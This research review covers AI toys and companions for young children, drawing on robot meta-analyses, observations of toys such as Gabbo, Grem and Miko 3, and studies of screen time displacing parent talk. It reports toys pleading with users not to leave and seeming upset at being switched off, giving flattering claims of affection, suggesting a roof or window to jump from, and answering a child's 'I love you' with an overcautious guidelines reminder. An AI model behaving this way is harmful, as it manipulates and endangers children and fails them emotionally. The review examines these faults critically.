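The children rated Fluffo below their parents in every category, but the gap was smallest for knowing things. Five- and six-year-olds may therefore see an AI as a good source of information while having more doubts about its feelings. However, a child can think that Fluffo is able to learn without believing what it says. To measure trust directly, researchers could have an AI call a spoon a shoe, then see whether the child still accepts its name for an object she has never seen.

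Misplaced trust is a practical problem because the machines make mistakes that a child can't easily detect. ELLA sometimes misheard a correct answer and responded as if it were wrong. A child who thinks the robot knows everything may then doubt herself, where an adult would suspect the microphone. After a recognition error made him miss a story, one four-year-old said he didn't like ELLA because "she doesn't want to talk to me".

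### Can robots teach social skills?

Most of these studies measured words and stories. Robots have a longer record in teaching social and emotional skills, such as recognising feelings, cooperating and managing worry. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development*, combined 166 effects from 66 studies with 3,468 participants. The table gives average effects as Hedges' g:

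| Results included | Number of effects | Average effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All robots | 166 | 0.32 | 0.16 to 0.49 |
| Generative-AI robots | 13 | 0.47 | 0.13 to 0.82 |
| Conventional robots | 153 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.48 |
| Robots as tutors | 62 | 0.44 | 0.23 to 0.64 |
| Robots as peers or companions | 70 | 0.32 | −0.02 to 0.65 |
| Peers or companions, with typically developing children only | 28 | 0.07 | −0.57 to 0.71 |

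Generative-AI robots look better than conventional ones, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). With only 13 effects, they could be anywhere from about 0.2 SD worse to nearly 0.6 SD better. The 0.47 is therefore not proof that language models have improved social robots.

The role a robot plays matters more for AI companions. Robot tutors had a clear benefit, but the average effect of robot peers and companions was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among children without special needs, the estimated effect of companion robots is close to zero, but so uncertain that the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm. Companion robots helped children with special needs (0.45 SD), many of whom were probably in programmes designed around a particular difficulty.

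Zhang and colleagues divided the participants, who were 2.5 to 18.5 years old, into two groups, split at almost age nine. The younger group gained 0.30 SD, about the same as the older one, but there is no separate figure for preschoolers. An earlier meta-analysis of 22 studies of children up to age eight found an effect about twice as large (0.65 SD). Zhang and colleagues think their average may be lower partly because they included a wider range of outcomes.

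Some of those outcomes, such as taking turns with robots and trusting them, are a poor guide to how children get on with people. A child could become better at taking turns with a robot without becoming any more patient with her brother.

The average gain is also hard to interpret because most studies in this field compare robots with either human-led teaching or another technology, according to Zhang and colleagues. A gain of 0.3 SD would be remarkable over a good teacher but modest over a dull tablet exercise, and the average combines both kinds of comparison. The meta-analysis didn't test whether the type of comparison changed the result, or whether gains lasted after the robot was gone. Twenty-seven of the studies also had a high risk of bias in how they assigned children to groups.

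### From a short lesson to an open-ended companion

The AI lessons in these studies were brief. Xu's lasted 15 minutes, and children in the ELLA study spent an average of 1.4 hours in total with the robot. *Do the Effects of a Preschool Language Intervention Last* tested a much longer programme, in which trained teachers held 90 sessions over 30 weeks with preschoolers who had small vocabularies. The children's spoken language had improved by 0.84 SD immediately afterwards. Because the AI lessons were so much shorter, their modest results don't show the limit of what AI could teach.

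A child with a talking bear at home could use it for more than 1.4 hours in a weekend, but without a lesson plan. In the studies, an adult chose the book or the words, and the session had a definite end. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026), a review of research on language models in families, also describes several activities built around bounded sessions. In the studies, adults usually stayed nearby too. An experimenter sat in the room during Xu's second trial, and parents or siblings were present for most of ELLA's stories. *Designing an AI-Responsive Early Childhood Curriculum* (Herlina, Apriyansyah and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 29 studies of generative AI in early education, in which the benefits consistently depended on an adult's active involvement.

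The results should apply best to a companion that sometimes acts as a tutor. If an AI teddy bear reads a story and asks good questions about it, a five-year-old will probably understand the story better than if the bear had only read it aloud. She may also learn some of the words, particularly if she hears them again at dinner.

In open-ended talk, by contrast, the child chooses the subject, and she may go from dragons to her sore knee to whether Grandma is going to die. A language model can follow these changes, which Xu's scripted speaker could not, and its answers could teach her something or mislead her. None of these trials measured what children learn from such conversations, or what they come to expect of a partner that is always available to talk.

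## How well do AI toys respond to small children?

The speakers and robots in these reading trials followed researchers' lesson plans, and in some studies a person secretly chose the robot's replies. A toy from a shop has to recognise, interpret and answer a child's speech without help, often in a noisy room. Two university teams have watched children play with such toys. Journalists and consumer groups have also tested them, but their testers are adults trying to find out what a toy will say, so they may uncover faults that a child would never meet.

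### Fourteen preschoolers and Gabbo

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge published their study of AI toys in March 2026. They began by surveying early-years practitioners. According to the university's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information on AI safety, and 69% said the sector needed more guidance. The survey had 39 respondents, according to the jobs website AcademicJobs, so 69% would be about 27 people.

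The team then held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* reports that people in the sector could imagine AI toys helping with language and communication, but thought the toys shouldn't take on social roles such as friendship. They also feared that any benefits would reach only families who could afford the toys.

For the observations, 14 children aged three to five played with Gabbo, Curio's soft toy, at children's centres in London in spring 2025, with parents present. The study focused on disadvantaged areas. After the play sessions, the researchers interviewed each child, using a drawing activity to help the conversation along, and then a parent. Charitable foundations funded the work. With only 14 children, the study can show which failures happen in ordinary play, but not how common they are.

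Many of the failures were in turn-taking. Gabbo's microphone didn't pick up anything a child said while the toy was talking. Goodacre said in Wired's *The New Wild West of AI Kids’ Toys* (2026) that this disrupted games such as counting together. *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support* (Restin, 2026) reports that the toy also started talking when a child had only paused for a second. Some children carried on happily, while others became visibly frustrated.

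Gabbo performed worst when a third person joined in. It sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, and Goodacre said that three-way turn-taking was "virtually impossible". Yet *A super-duper awesome pet*, the team's paper on the play sessions, found that the children wanted to include other people. Gabbo's difficulty with three-way play is a serious weakness because young children often learn most from a screen or robot when a parent takes part.

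### Where the replies went wrong

A three-year-old told the AI toy Gabbo, "I'm sad." It answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot," and asked what they should talk about next. Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* reports that the toy had misheard the sentence as "you're sad". If so, the reply was irrelevant because of a speech-recognition error, and the language model gave a reasonable answer to the words it received.

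As a result, Gabbo's response didn't fit the boy's feelings. It couldn't see his face, so it had no way to detect its mistake and steered the conversation back to fun. The Cambridge researchers say this may have signalled to the child that his sadness was unimportant.

Wired describes a similar moment, perhaps the same one, in which a parent said "You're sad" to the child and the toy cheerfully replied. In that version, the parent was already responding sensitively to the child when the toy interrupted.

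The second failure came when another three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present. Gabbo heard the child correctly but replied, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. The reply was prompt and mentioned the right object, but it wasn't relevant to what the child meant because it ignored the pretending. Gabbo didn't need a camera to get this right, since a grandmother on the phone would probably have said, "Ooh, is that for me?" Language models can play make-believe in text, so the problem was more likely Gabbo's instructions or its particular model than a limit of the technology.

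Three-year-old Evie had the same problem at bedtime. When she wanted to put Gabbo to bed, it told her it never got tired and was always ready for more fun, Restin reports. Putting a doll to bed lets a child practise looking after somebody else, but Gabbo's reply rejected the pretence that it needed care. A silent doll would have been better here because it wouldn't have contradicted her.

In the third exchange, a five-year-old said, "I love you." Gabbo's reply began, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." The software seems to have recognised her words correctly and then triggered a safety rule written for adults. The reply was well timed but did not fit the feeling she had expressed at all. Gibson told Dezeen that the guardrail may have overcompensated, and that a toy should answer such a remark kindly without claiming to love the child back.

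One pretend game did work. Gabbo proposed a spaceship race and said "Three", a girl continued with "Two, one", and Gabbo finished with "Blast off!" Goodacre suspects the game worked because the toy started it, and she asks whether play should depend on the toy making the decisions. A countdown is also very predictable, so it is a weak test of whether a toy can follow a child's ideas.

### Older children lose patience

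School-age children can explain what annoys them about a toy. In *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) gave eight children aged 6 to 11 three Curio toys: Gabbo, Grem and a plush rocket named Grok. The children played in small groups over two sessions at the University of Washington in October 2025, and the researchers analysed 262 minutes of video and the toys' conversation logs. The children belonged to a group that regularly helps design technology, so they had practice criticising it.

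The children began by asking the toys their names, birthdays and favourite colours. The trouble started when they wanted a toy to stop. An adult had told them to say "go to sleep", but one boy, Elias, tried "Go to bed" and then "can you go to bed for like two seconds". The toy kept suggesting activities, and Elias complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Any recent language model can interpret "go to bed", so the toy's off switch probably depended on a fixed phrase.

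Nina, another child in the study, asked Grem for a story and later told it to continue. Grem either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today, as if the conversation had just begun. She shook it, asked whether it was awake and repeated her request, before deciding, "Yeah, this thing does not work." Other children spoke louder, reworded their requests or banged the toy on the head. The children made nearly all the effort to repair these conversations. Two boys said that Amazon's Alexa interrupts less and responds faster, which suggests that a better-engineered toy could avoid some of these problems.

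Toys could also disappoint by not responding to touch. Elias tickled a toy's toes, wanting it to laugh, but it didn't react. When he complained, the toy explained that it couldn't be tickled.

As the sessions went on, some children began insulting the toys, calling them "ugly", "dumb" and "evil". The toys stayed friendly and often apologised. When a boy talked about "killing Grok", the toy apparently heard "killing rocks" and carried on cheerfully. Dangol and colleagues argue that the children escalated because nothing they said had consequences. The toys were equally warm whatever the children did, which resembles the non-contingent approval that Compton and Nagendran criticise in chatbots.

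But the study can't show that the friendliness caused the insults. The toys had also frustrated the children, who were playing in groups and perhaps showing off. Children are rough with silent toys too, and the researchers point out that pretend aggression is part of ordinary play. They could test their explanation by comparing a toy that always stays cheerful with one that objects to insults.

In *If My Toy Could Talk* (October 2026), Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues let 76 children aged seven to nine, at five elementary schools, decide what a toy should be like. Over two weeks of lessons, each child brought a favourite toy, uploaded its photo to a program called ToyTalk, and described its job, personality and rules. The child then chatted with the character on a screen by voice or text.

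Most children gave their toys kind personalities and supportive roles. They mainly tested who the toy was and what it knew, but also checked its memory and asked about relationships. When the toy gave an answer that didn't fit, they usually corrected it, persisted or tested it again, and few went back to change its settings. Perhaps they saw the character as someone they could correct by talking, though typing another message is also easier than reopening a menu. Teachers could plant factual errors in the replies as part of the lesson, so the mismatches don't show how often such a system makes mistakes on its own. The study is also of little use for understanding three-year-olds, who couldn't fill in the form.

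### Mishearing and delay

Even a few speech-recognition errors can spoil a conversation. Ahmed Attia and colleagues (2023) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition software, on recordings of children in about third to fifth grade talking to an on-screen science tutor. It made roughly 13 errors per 100 words, and about 9 after further training on children's speech. If errors fell at random, Whisper would transcribe a five-word sentence correctly about half of the time before the extra training and 62% of the time after it.

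Preschoolers' speech is harder for software to recognize than these children's, because preschoolers' pronunciation is less settled and developers have fewer recordings of them to train on. Preschoolers also use short sentences, in which one wrong word can change the meaning. When a toy mistook "I'm" for "you're", it took a child's statement about being sad to be about the toy.

Mishearing can also trigger a toy's safety response. In November 2026 a BBC reporter asked a plush toy, sold in Britain as My Baby Bunny for children as young as three, to define the word "sexual". It apparently misheard her, said it couldn't help with "killing you", and told her to call the emergency services (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). It apologised when she said she hadn't mentioned self-harm, but few three-year-olds would know how to correct it. Curio's Grem did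 better in the same investigation. It referred sensitive questions, such as how to run away from home, to adults.

Delay is harder to quantify. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and the Washington team both describe delayed replies, but neither gives times in seconds. For comparison, Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed people's answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about a fifth of a second. People can reply so fast only because they prepare an answer while the other person is still talking.

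A toy that waits for silence before replying can't match the speed of human conversation. If its software waits one second to be sure that a child has finished, the gap is already five times the human average before the language model starts on a reply. Shortening the wait would reduce the lag but cut off more children who had stopped to think, and lengthening it would do the reverse.

### What adult testers found

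For Common Sense Media's January 2026 assessment, researchers talked to the AI toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 through accounts set to ages 6 to 13, using both planned questions and free play. Simple requests such as "tell me a joke" often worked, but the toys also froze mid-sentence and forgot what a tester had said moments earlier. When one tester told Miko 3 that she was sitting down next to it, it responded with a fact about a pop song called "Sit Next to Me".

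The testers rated 27% of the toys' outputs as inappropriate for children. That figure depends on their own scoring rules and on their questions, some of which were about drugs and self-harm, so it doesn't measure how often the toys would reply inappropriately in ordinary play.

In a Common Sense Media poll, only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said a toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes from the 27% that the true rate is much higher, but the 27% is a percentage of replies and the 4% is a percentage of parents, so both could be accurate. Another 33% of parents weren't sure, which shows that parents have limited knowledge of these conversations.

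Individual replies are more informative than the percentage. A tester with an account for an eight-year-old told Miko 3 that she liked jumping off her bunk and asked where else she could jump from. It suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window", and told her to be safe. The reply stayed on the topic she had chosen, so it was contingent. It wasn't sensitive, because a sensitive adult would have recognised the danger.

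Sensitivity also includes noticing when a child has had enough. A parent who sees a baby look away during play can wait for him to look back, but some AI toys have tried to prolong the interaction. When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages to win back her attention. R.J. Cross of the Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), an American consumer organisation, told Wired that Miko 3 sometimes seemed upset when she tried to turn it off and suggested another activity. Curio's Grok responded similarly when PIRG told it "I want to leave". The children in the Cambridge study didn't encounter this behaviour.

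Common Sense Media's overall verdict that the risk is "unacceptable" goes further than these observations. It also reflects concerns about privacy and subscriptions, and a prediction that agreeable toys will make real friendships seem difficult. The testers could observe how agreeable the toys were, but not how this affected friendships, because no child took part.

### Hugs, kisses and "I love you"

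Children in the Cambridge study hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it. One boy called it his friend, and another child suggested playing hide-and-seek. In Washington, a girl named Ivy hugged a toy after it said its favourite number was seven. She was later disappointed that it had no phone number, because she wanted it to be able to talk to the children at any time.

Goodacre cautions that such behaviour may simply reflect a vivid imagination. Small children also kiss teddy bears that don't talk, and neither study gave the children a silent version of the same toy for comparison. The hugs therefore don't show that conversation made the children fonder of the toy, or that they believed it loved them back. Stronger evidence of attachment would be a child going to the toy for comfort when she was hurt, or being unusually upset when it was away, but a single play session can't show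 either.

The toys' answers could still affect what a child comes to believe, and manufacturers have made very different choices. Gabbo responded to a declaration of love with a reminder about guidelines, which could hurt a child's feelings. When an adult tester asked Miko 3 whether it liked talking to her as much as she liked talking to it, it replied, "Not as much as I like you," which could mislead a child about what the toy feels. Dangol warns in the University of Washington's *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) that AI toys could manipulate children into attachment. This is a reasonable concern about flattering replies, but her team didn't see it happen.

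Curio, which makes Gabbo, says on its blog that people's brains treat something that responds in real time as a social partner, so children end up treating AI toys more like friends. It leaves open what this means for a child.

### When the company closes

A child's AI friend can stop working even if nobody breaks the toy. In December 2024 Embodied, the American company behind the robot Moxie, told customers that it was shutting down because a funding round had failed. Moxie cost about $800 and was intended for children aged five to ten. It needed the company's servers to hold a conversation, so owners risked being left with a robot that no longer talked.

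Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain the news, and some families posted videos of their children crying. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners run Moxie from a home computer. The videos show that some children were very upset, but parents are more likely to film a crying child than a calm one, and nobody has published a study of how the children were doing months later. A child may also grieve for a teddy bear lost on a train, but the loss of Moxie was a company's decision, which parents couldn't have prevented by being careful.

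A less obvious break can happen when a company changes a toy's language model. FoloToy's Kumma bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o when PIRG's testers got it to discuss sex and explain how to find a knife. FoloToy suspended sales for two weeks, and OpenAI said it was cutting off the company's access. Weeks later, Wired reports, PIRG's bear was running on GPT-5.1 anyway, and by April 2026 it had switched to a model called Folo F1 StoryAgent Beta. The new model may well be safer, but the bear may suddenly seem to have a different personality to a child who talks to it every night.

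Requests for payment can also interrupt a child's relationship with a toy. The Washington researchers showed children a comic in which a toy forgets a girl's friends and asks for a subscription to extend its memory. Sofia, one of the children, accepted the toy's explanation and started negotiating as if the toy had set the price, asking whether she really needed to pay $4.99 a month.

### Which faults will better models remove?

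Manufacturers mostly describe the problems as temporary or within parents' control. Curio told Wired that it welcomes independent research, and that misunderstandings and limits in imaginative play are "areas where the technology continues to improve". Miko said that its products are designed for children aged five to ten, and that parents can now switch off open-ended conversation. FoloToy, Alilo and Miriat, whose toys had produced inappropriate or political content in tests, didn't reply. The BBC couldn't find out who makes My Baby Bunny.

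Curio is probably right about many of the faults. The Cambridge sessions took place in spring 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then. Other faults come from the maker's choices or from the toy's body, and a better model would do little about them:

| Fault | Component that fails | What it would take to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing a child's words | Relevance | Speech recognition trained on young children |
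| Lag, and talking over the child | Timing | Software that listens while it speaks and predicts when a turn will end |
| Answering a remark meant for someone else | Relevance | Telling voices apart, and often seeing who is facing whom |
| Taking pretend play literally | Relevance | A better model or different instructions |
| Cold or gushing replies to affection | Emotional fit | A decision by the maker about what the toy should say |
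| Begging a child to stay | Emotional fit | A maker willing to accept shorter sessions |
| Missing a sad face or a pointing finger | Bodily cues | A camera in the child's bedroom or playroom |
| No lap, no arms and no comforting touch | Bodily cues | A different body, which software can't supply |
| No real needs | Needs and shared history | No known fix; a script can only imitate them |

The faults that are easiest for engineers to fix matter most for children who already talk well. A one-year-old who cries and holds up her arms wants someone to pick her up, and a soft toy couldn't do that even if it could use a camera to detect what she wanted.

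Better hearing and timing would also change how long children want to play. Cross distinguishes the problems of AI toys that don't work from those of toys that work too well and present themselves as a best friend. Nina gave up on Grem because it couldn't finish a story, which left her free to do something else. If it had told that story well, and then another, she might have kept listening.

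## Does time with an AI companion replace talk with people?

The longer an AI toy keeps a child listening, the less time she has for other things. If she would otherwise have been talking with people, losing that conversation could matter more than anything the toy says. Half an hour of good questions about volcanoes is a gain for a four-year-old who would have been alone with her bricks, but perhaps not for one who would have been helping her father make soup.

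Researchers have studied displacement mainly with older technology that competes for the same time: electronic toys, television and parents' phones.

### Play with noisy toys

Sosa (2016), in *Association of the type of toy used during play*, compared how 26 parents talked with their babies, aged 10 to 16 months, while playing with electronic toys, traditional toys and books in 15-minute sessions at home. The electronic toys were a baby laptop, a talking farm and a baby mobile phone; the traditional toys were a wooden puzzle, a shape-sorter and rubber blocks; and the books were five board books (PsyPost, *How does type of toy affect quantity quality of language*).

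| Parents' speech, per minute | Electronic toys | Traditional toys | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 40 | 56 | 67 |
| Words from three categories of meaning that Sosa tracked | 1.9 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Parents said 29% fewer words with the electronic toys than with the traditional ones. They also answered their babies less often, and the pairs took fewer conversational turns. The same parents used the electronic toys, the traditional toys and the books, so talkative parents choosing books can't explain the differences. Sosa concludes that parents should avoid electronic toys, but the study covered only a few short sessions. Parents might talk more later in the day to make up for it, and nobody tested the babies' language afterwards.

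*Electronic Toys Decrease the Quantity and Lexical Diversity of Spoken Language* reports that children with and without autism also talked less, and used fewer different words, with electronic toys than with traditional ones. The toys' songs and animal sounds often interrupted the children or left them little room to speak.

An AI toy should give the child more chance to talk, because it stops and waits for an answer, but it may not help her parent do so. The child's next remark goes to the toy, and Gabbo could barely handle a third person joining in. Sosa's result is therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when a parent and child play with an AI toy together, but it doesn't apply to a child who would otherwise have played alone.

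### Screens and conversation at home

The Australian project that linked conversational turns to language scores also measured screen time. Brushe, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk*, analysed day-long LENA recordings of 220 children, made every six months from age 12 to 36 months. Whenever the software detected electronic noise, researchers listened to the recording and decided whether it came from a screen or another source, such as a microwave. The measure therefore doesn't depend on parents' memory or honesty, but it misses silent screens.

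Average screen time rose from 88 minutes a day at 12 months to 172 minutes at 36 months. At 36 months, each additional minute was associated with 6.6 fewer adult words, 4.9 fewer sounds from the child and 1.1 fewer conversational turns, after the researchers adjusted for age, the mother's education and other differences. They found no clear link at 12 months. If every minute has the same effect, a child has 68 fewer conversational turns for each hour of screen time at age three.

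The estimated loss is very large. Three-year-olds in the study averaged 734 conversational turns a day. If they were awake for 12 hours, the estimate implies about 1.3 turns a minute with no screen on and 0.2 with one on, so conversation would almost stop during screen time.

The true loss may be smaller. Before the adjustments, three-year-olds with more screen time had slightly more turns, though the link could have been chance. Ignoring age could have hidden a real loss, because children watch more and talk more as they get older. But adjusting for age can also exaggerate the loss. Turns levelled off after age two while screen time kept rising, so a model in which talk increases steadily with age would make some of the levelling-off look like an effect of screens.

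An older study that Brushe and colleagues describe avoids some of these problems by comparing the same child on different days. In 2009 Dimitri Christakis and his team analysed recordings of 329 children aged 2 to 48 months. Children took fewer conversational turns (by 0.2 SD) and made fewer sounds on days when they heard a lot of television than on days when they heard little. Each extra hour of television was associated with 770 fewer adult words. Lasting differences between families can't explain this, though a parent who is exhausted one day might both talk less and leave the television on.

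### How much does screen time predict language?

*Associations Between Screen Use and Child Language Skills* (2020), by Sheri Madigan and colleagues, combined 42 studies of 18,905 children aged up to 12. The correlation between screen time and language skills was −0.14, so screen time accounts for about 2% of the variation in children's language skills. With a correlation of that size, about 46% of children with above-average screen time have above-average language skills, compared with 54% of children with below-average screen time.

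In the Australian data, the standard deviation of screen time at age three was 135 minutes a day. A child who watched that much more than average would be expected to score about 2 points lower on a language test with a standard deviation of 15. That is a small difference for so much extra screen time, and the screen time may not have caused it.

One reason for doubt is that families who use screens more also differ in other ways. In Children of the 2020s, a large English study, two-year-olds watched screens for an average of 127 minutes a day. According to Community Practitioner's *England*, those who watched most, at around five hours, could say fewer of the test words than those who watched for about 44 minutes. But Computing at School's *What the new Children of the 2020s research on screen time means* notes that screen time was also higher in disadvantaged families and where the main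 caregiver had mental health difficulties. Either could reduce conversation regardless of screen time. Three British news organisations reported that screens damaged toddlers' speech, then amended their articles after they were contacted by Full Fact, the fact-checking organisation that published *Government research doesn’t prove screen time ‘damages’ toddlers’ speech* (2026).

The review *Beyond Screen Time* points out that the influence could also run the other way. A two-year-old may get more cartoons because they say little or are hard to settle. Another review, *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children*, reports that in some studies the link weakened or lost statistical significance once researchers accounted for differences such as parents' education.

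Screens may displace particular kinds of talk. *High rates of screen time linked to specific differences in toddler vocabulary* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 388 caregivers of toddlers by Sarah Kucker and colleagues. Toddlers who watched more video had a smaller share of body-part words in their vocabularies. Children learn these words more easily when they can touch the part being named, as when someone washes or dresses them. However, the heavy viewers had a larger share of words for people and furniture. Because the survey was done at a single point in time, it can't show that video caused either difference.

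### When the parent is distracted

Parents can also displace conversation by using a device themselves. Babies protested when parents did this in the phone versions of the still-face procedure, and experiments with older children have measured how much talk is lost. Chamam, Forcella and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of digital and non-digital parental distraction on parent-child interaction and communication*, observed 50 parents playing with children aged one to three, using tablet and paper questionnaires as distractions. Parents who got a questionnaire went from speaking about 390 words in five minutes to 278, with no detectable difference between tablet and paper. The children talked and gestured about as much as before, perhaps because they were trying to regain their parents' attention.

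*Quality of Mother-Child Interaction Before, During, and After Smartphone Use* reports a similar result with 54 toddlers. Mothers became less responsive whether they answered questions on a phone or on paper, and their responsiveness recovered afterwards. During the interruption, their toddlers made about one more friendly bid for attention a minute than toddlers whose mothers kept playing. Both experiments had fewer than 21 families in each group, so they could have missed a modest difference between screens and paper.

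In daily life, phones may still be the bigger problem because parents carry them everywhere and phones, unlike paper questionnaires, send alerts. The same article describes playground observations in which parents who were reading a magazine or chatting also responded less to their children, but phones reduced responsiveness more. Long stretches of phone use may do more harm than frequent glances. Mikić and colleagues cite a playground study in which mothers who used their phones for longer were less sensitive, while how often they used them made no difference.

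In an experiment by Jessa Reed, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff, 38 mothers taught their two-year-olds two new words, and a phone call interrupted one of the lessons. The children were more likely to learn the uninterrupted word, although their mothers said both words equally often. The University of Wollongong's *Research finds parents’ screen time may hinder child development* summarises a meta-analysis of longer-term research, covering 21 studies and almost 15,000 children under five. Parents' device use near their children was associated with slightly poorer thinking skills and social behaviour, but families who use devices more may also differ in other ways.

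AI could add to this distraction through the parent's own use of it or through the child's. A parent might spend longer with a chatbot than she would have spent looking something up. She might also stop listening for her son's questions once she knows that his AI bear will answer them.

### When AI adds conversation

Some of the time a child spends with an AI companion would otherwise have been silent. Parents have to cook, work and look after other children, and when a four-year-old is alone in the next room, a companion isn't replacing a conversation. Quiet play has its own value, since a child can pretend that spoons are a family without anyone asking her about it, but it doesn't involve conversational turns.

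A break may also help the parent. Kucker told Dolan that a few minutes of quiet while a child watches an educational show "may be helping you to then be a better parent later", which could more than make up for the screen time. This is plausible, but her survey didn't test it.

An AI companion might even get a family talking. A child who learns from her AI bear that lava is melted rock may mention it at dinner, and her grandfather may respond with a story about Etna. Parents can also join in when a child talks with the AI. In Madigan's meta-analysis, children whose parents watched screens with them had better language skills (a correlation of 0.16). But those parents may also read and talk to their children more. *Screen Time of Preschool-Aged Children and Their Mothers, and Children's Language Development* adjusted for age, birth order and the mother's education, and watching together was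 then no longer reliably associated with better vocabulary or general language. Time spent watching alone was still associated with poorer language.

Having a parent join in helped the Chinese kindergartners who read with a robot, but it didn't speed up conversation with Fluffo, the animated red panda. Parents may need something specific to do for their presence to help.

Çeri and Yılmaz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, suggest that AI is most likely to support a child's development when sessions have a time limit and a goal, an adult helps direct them, and they build towards human contact. They expect AI to substitute for people when a child uses it as a companion without structure or supervision. The distinction is sensible, but much of the evidence behind it comes from older children and from programmes for autistic children, so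 it is still a hypothesis for preschoolers.

They also criticise measuring digital life in hours, because an hour of fixed video then counts the same as an hour of conversation with a chatbot. Counting the two separately would be better, but it still wouldn't show what either one had replaced.

### Half an hour in numbers

A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the AI replaces. Take a three-year-old who has 734 conversational turns with people each day, the Australian average, and spends half an hour with an AI bear while no adult joins in. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

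- When she plays alone, she has no turns with people.
- She has 0.2 turns a minute with people while the television is on and 1.3 when no screen is on, as the Australian estimates imply for a 12-hour waking day.
- A good conversation with a parent runs at 3 turns a minute. This is within the range that Romeo and colleagues recorded in the busiest hour of slightly older children's days.
- She takes one turn a minute with the bear, so 30 in total. The slower pace reflects the study of Fluffo, in which children took far fewer turns with the AI than with a parent.

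The last column shows how much a turn with the bear would have to be worth, compared with a turn with a person, for her to neither gain nor lose overall.

| What the bear replaces | Human turns lost | Share of her daily turns | Break-even value of a turn with the bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing alone | 0 | 0% | Anything above zero |
| Television | 6 | 1% | 0.2 human turns |
| An average half-hour with no screen on | 39 | 5% | 1.3 human turns |
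| A good conversation with a parent | 90 | 12% | 3 human turns |

Nobody knows how much children gain from a conversational turn with an AI compared with a turn with a person. In Xu's trials, children understood a story about equally well whether a smart speaker or an adult asked the questions, so the two might be nearly equal for story comprehension. That benefit would be ample if an AI companion replaced television or solitary play, but far too little if it replaced a good conversation with a parent.

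The television figure is the least certain. If families talk as much with the television on as with it off, replacing half an hour of it with the bear would remove about 31 human turns instead of 6, and the bear would be a poor substitute for a programme the family watches together.

At the Australian model's rate of about one language point per 80 daily turns, a child who lost 90 turns a day throughout early childhood would end up about one point behind, or less if she only got the bear at three. Most families would fall in between. If the bear replaced solitary play on five days a week and a good conversation on the other two, she would lose an average of 26 turns a day, or about a third of a point. She would also lose more than language, because a father making soup with his daughter may find out that she is worried about nursery.

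### Children who hear little responsive talk

Thirty turns are 4% of the average three-year-old's daily total, but 24% of the total for a four-year-old at the fifth percentile of the Australian model, who has 126 turns a day. An AI companion could add a lot of conversation to her day if she used it when she would otherwise be in silence, but she could lose much of her talk with people if it replaced them.

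Parents may talk less with their children because they are depressed, work two jobs, or are caring for a sick relative, among other reasons. Poverty makes several of these more likely, although many poor parents talk with their children a great deal. *The education word gap emerges by 18 months*, another report from the Australian project, found a word gap by that age between children of mothers with more and less education.

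The argument for offering AI companions to children in homes under strain is that they would often replace very little talk with people. Screen time is already higher in these homes, so a talking bear might replace cartoons. Advice to talk more does little for a mother who gets home from her second job after bedtime. Treatment, better hours or a nursery place would probably help the family more, but they may take a year to arrive, which is a long wait for a four-year-old. If the bear reads to the child while her mother rests, the child may learn some words, and her mother may have more energy for her afterwards.

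The counterargument is that the same strain could lead a parent to let the toy replace some of the little conversation the child has. An exhausted parent has the strongest reason to hand over the toy at bedtime as well as during hours when the child would otherwise have no one to talk to. She also has the least time to sit with the child and correct the toy's mistakes, so the child is more likely to use it unsupervised, which worries Çeri and Yılmaz. The child may also benefit less from it. In the Beijing trial of a reading chatbot, the children who benefited already had stronger language skills, and speech-recognition errors cause the most trouble when a child can't rephrase what she said.

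Talking toys could also displace home visits by public services. A toy costs far less than a series of visits, so a local authority that is short of money might use it as a replacement. Suskind's more intensive home visits got parents to interact more with their children, but nobody has shown that a toy can do the same.

Within the ordinary range, the Australian model provides no evidence that each turn matters more to a child who has few. The predicted score rose by about one point per 100 turns both from very few turns to fairly few and from fairly many to very many. This pattern can't hold at the extreme low end, as the severe delays of children in Romanian institutions show.

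On balance, the case for an AI companion is reasonable for a four- or five-year-old who speaks clearly and would otherwise be alone or watching television. It is weak for a baby, even one whose mother is too ill to respond much, because the toy can't respond to a look or a raised arm. The baby needs another person, such as a grandparent or nursery worker, and her mother needs treatment. For the older child, the main question is whether people talk to her less after the toy arrives. A family support worker could check by recording an ordinary day before lending out the toy and another a month later, as long as the software analysing the recordings didn't count the toy's voice as an adult's.

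## Which features of an AI companion should help or harm early development?

A family support worker who lends out an AI toy has to choose among toys that can behave very differently. They might differ in whether they wait for a child who talks slowly, or whether they ask for another game when the story ends. No long-term study has compared versions of a toy that differ in a single feature, so predictions have to draw on experiments with people, screens and simpler machines.

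In the table, moderate confidence means researchers have tested something close to the feature at roughly the right age. Low confidence means the prediction depends on an untested step. No prediction is rated high confidence, and those about learning have better support than those about relationships.

| Feature | Predicted effect | Age | Finding behind it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt replies | More babbling and smoother conversation, but few new words from timing alone | Babbling from about 6 months, conversation from 2 years | Well-timed replies improved babbling, but a well-timed shape taught toddlers no words | Moderate |
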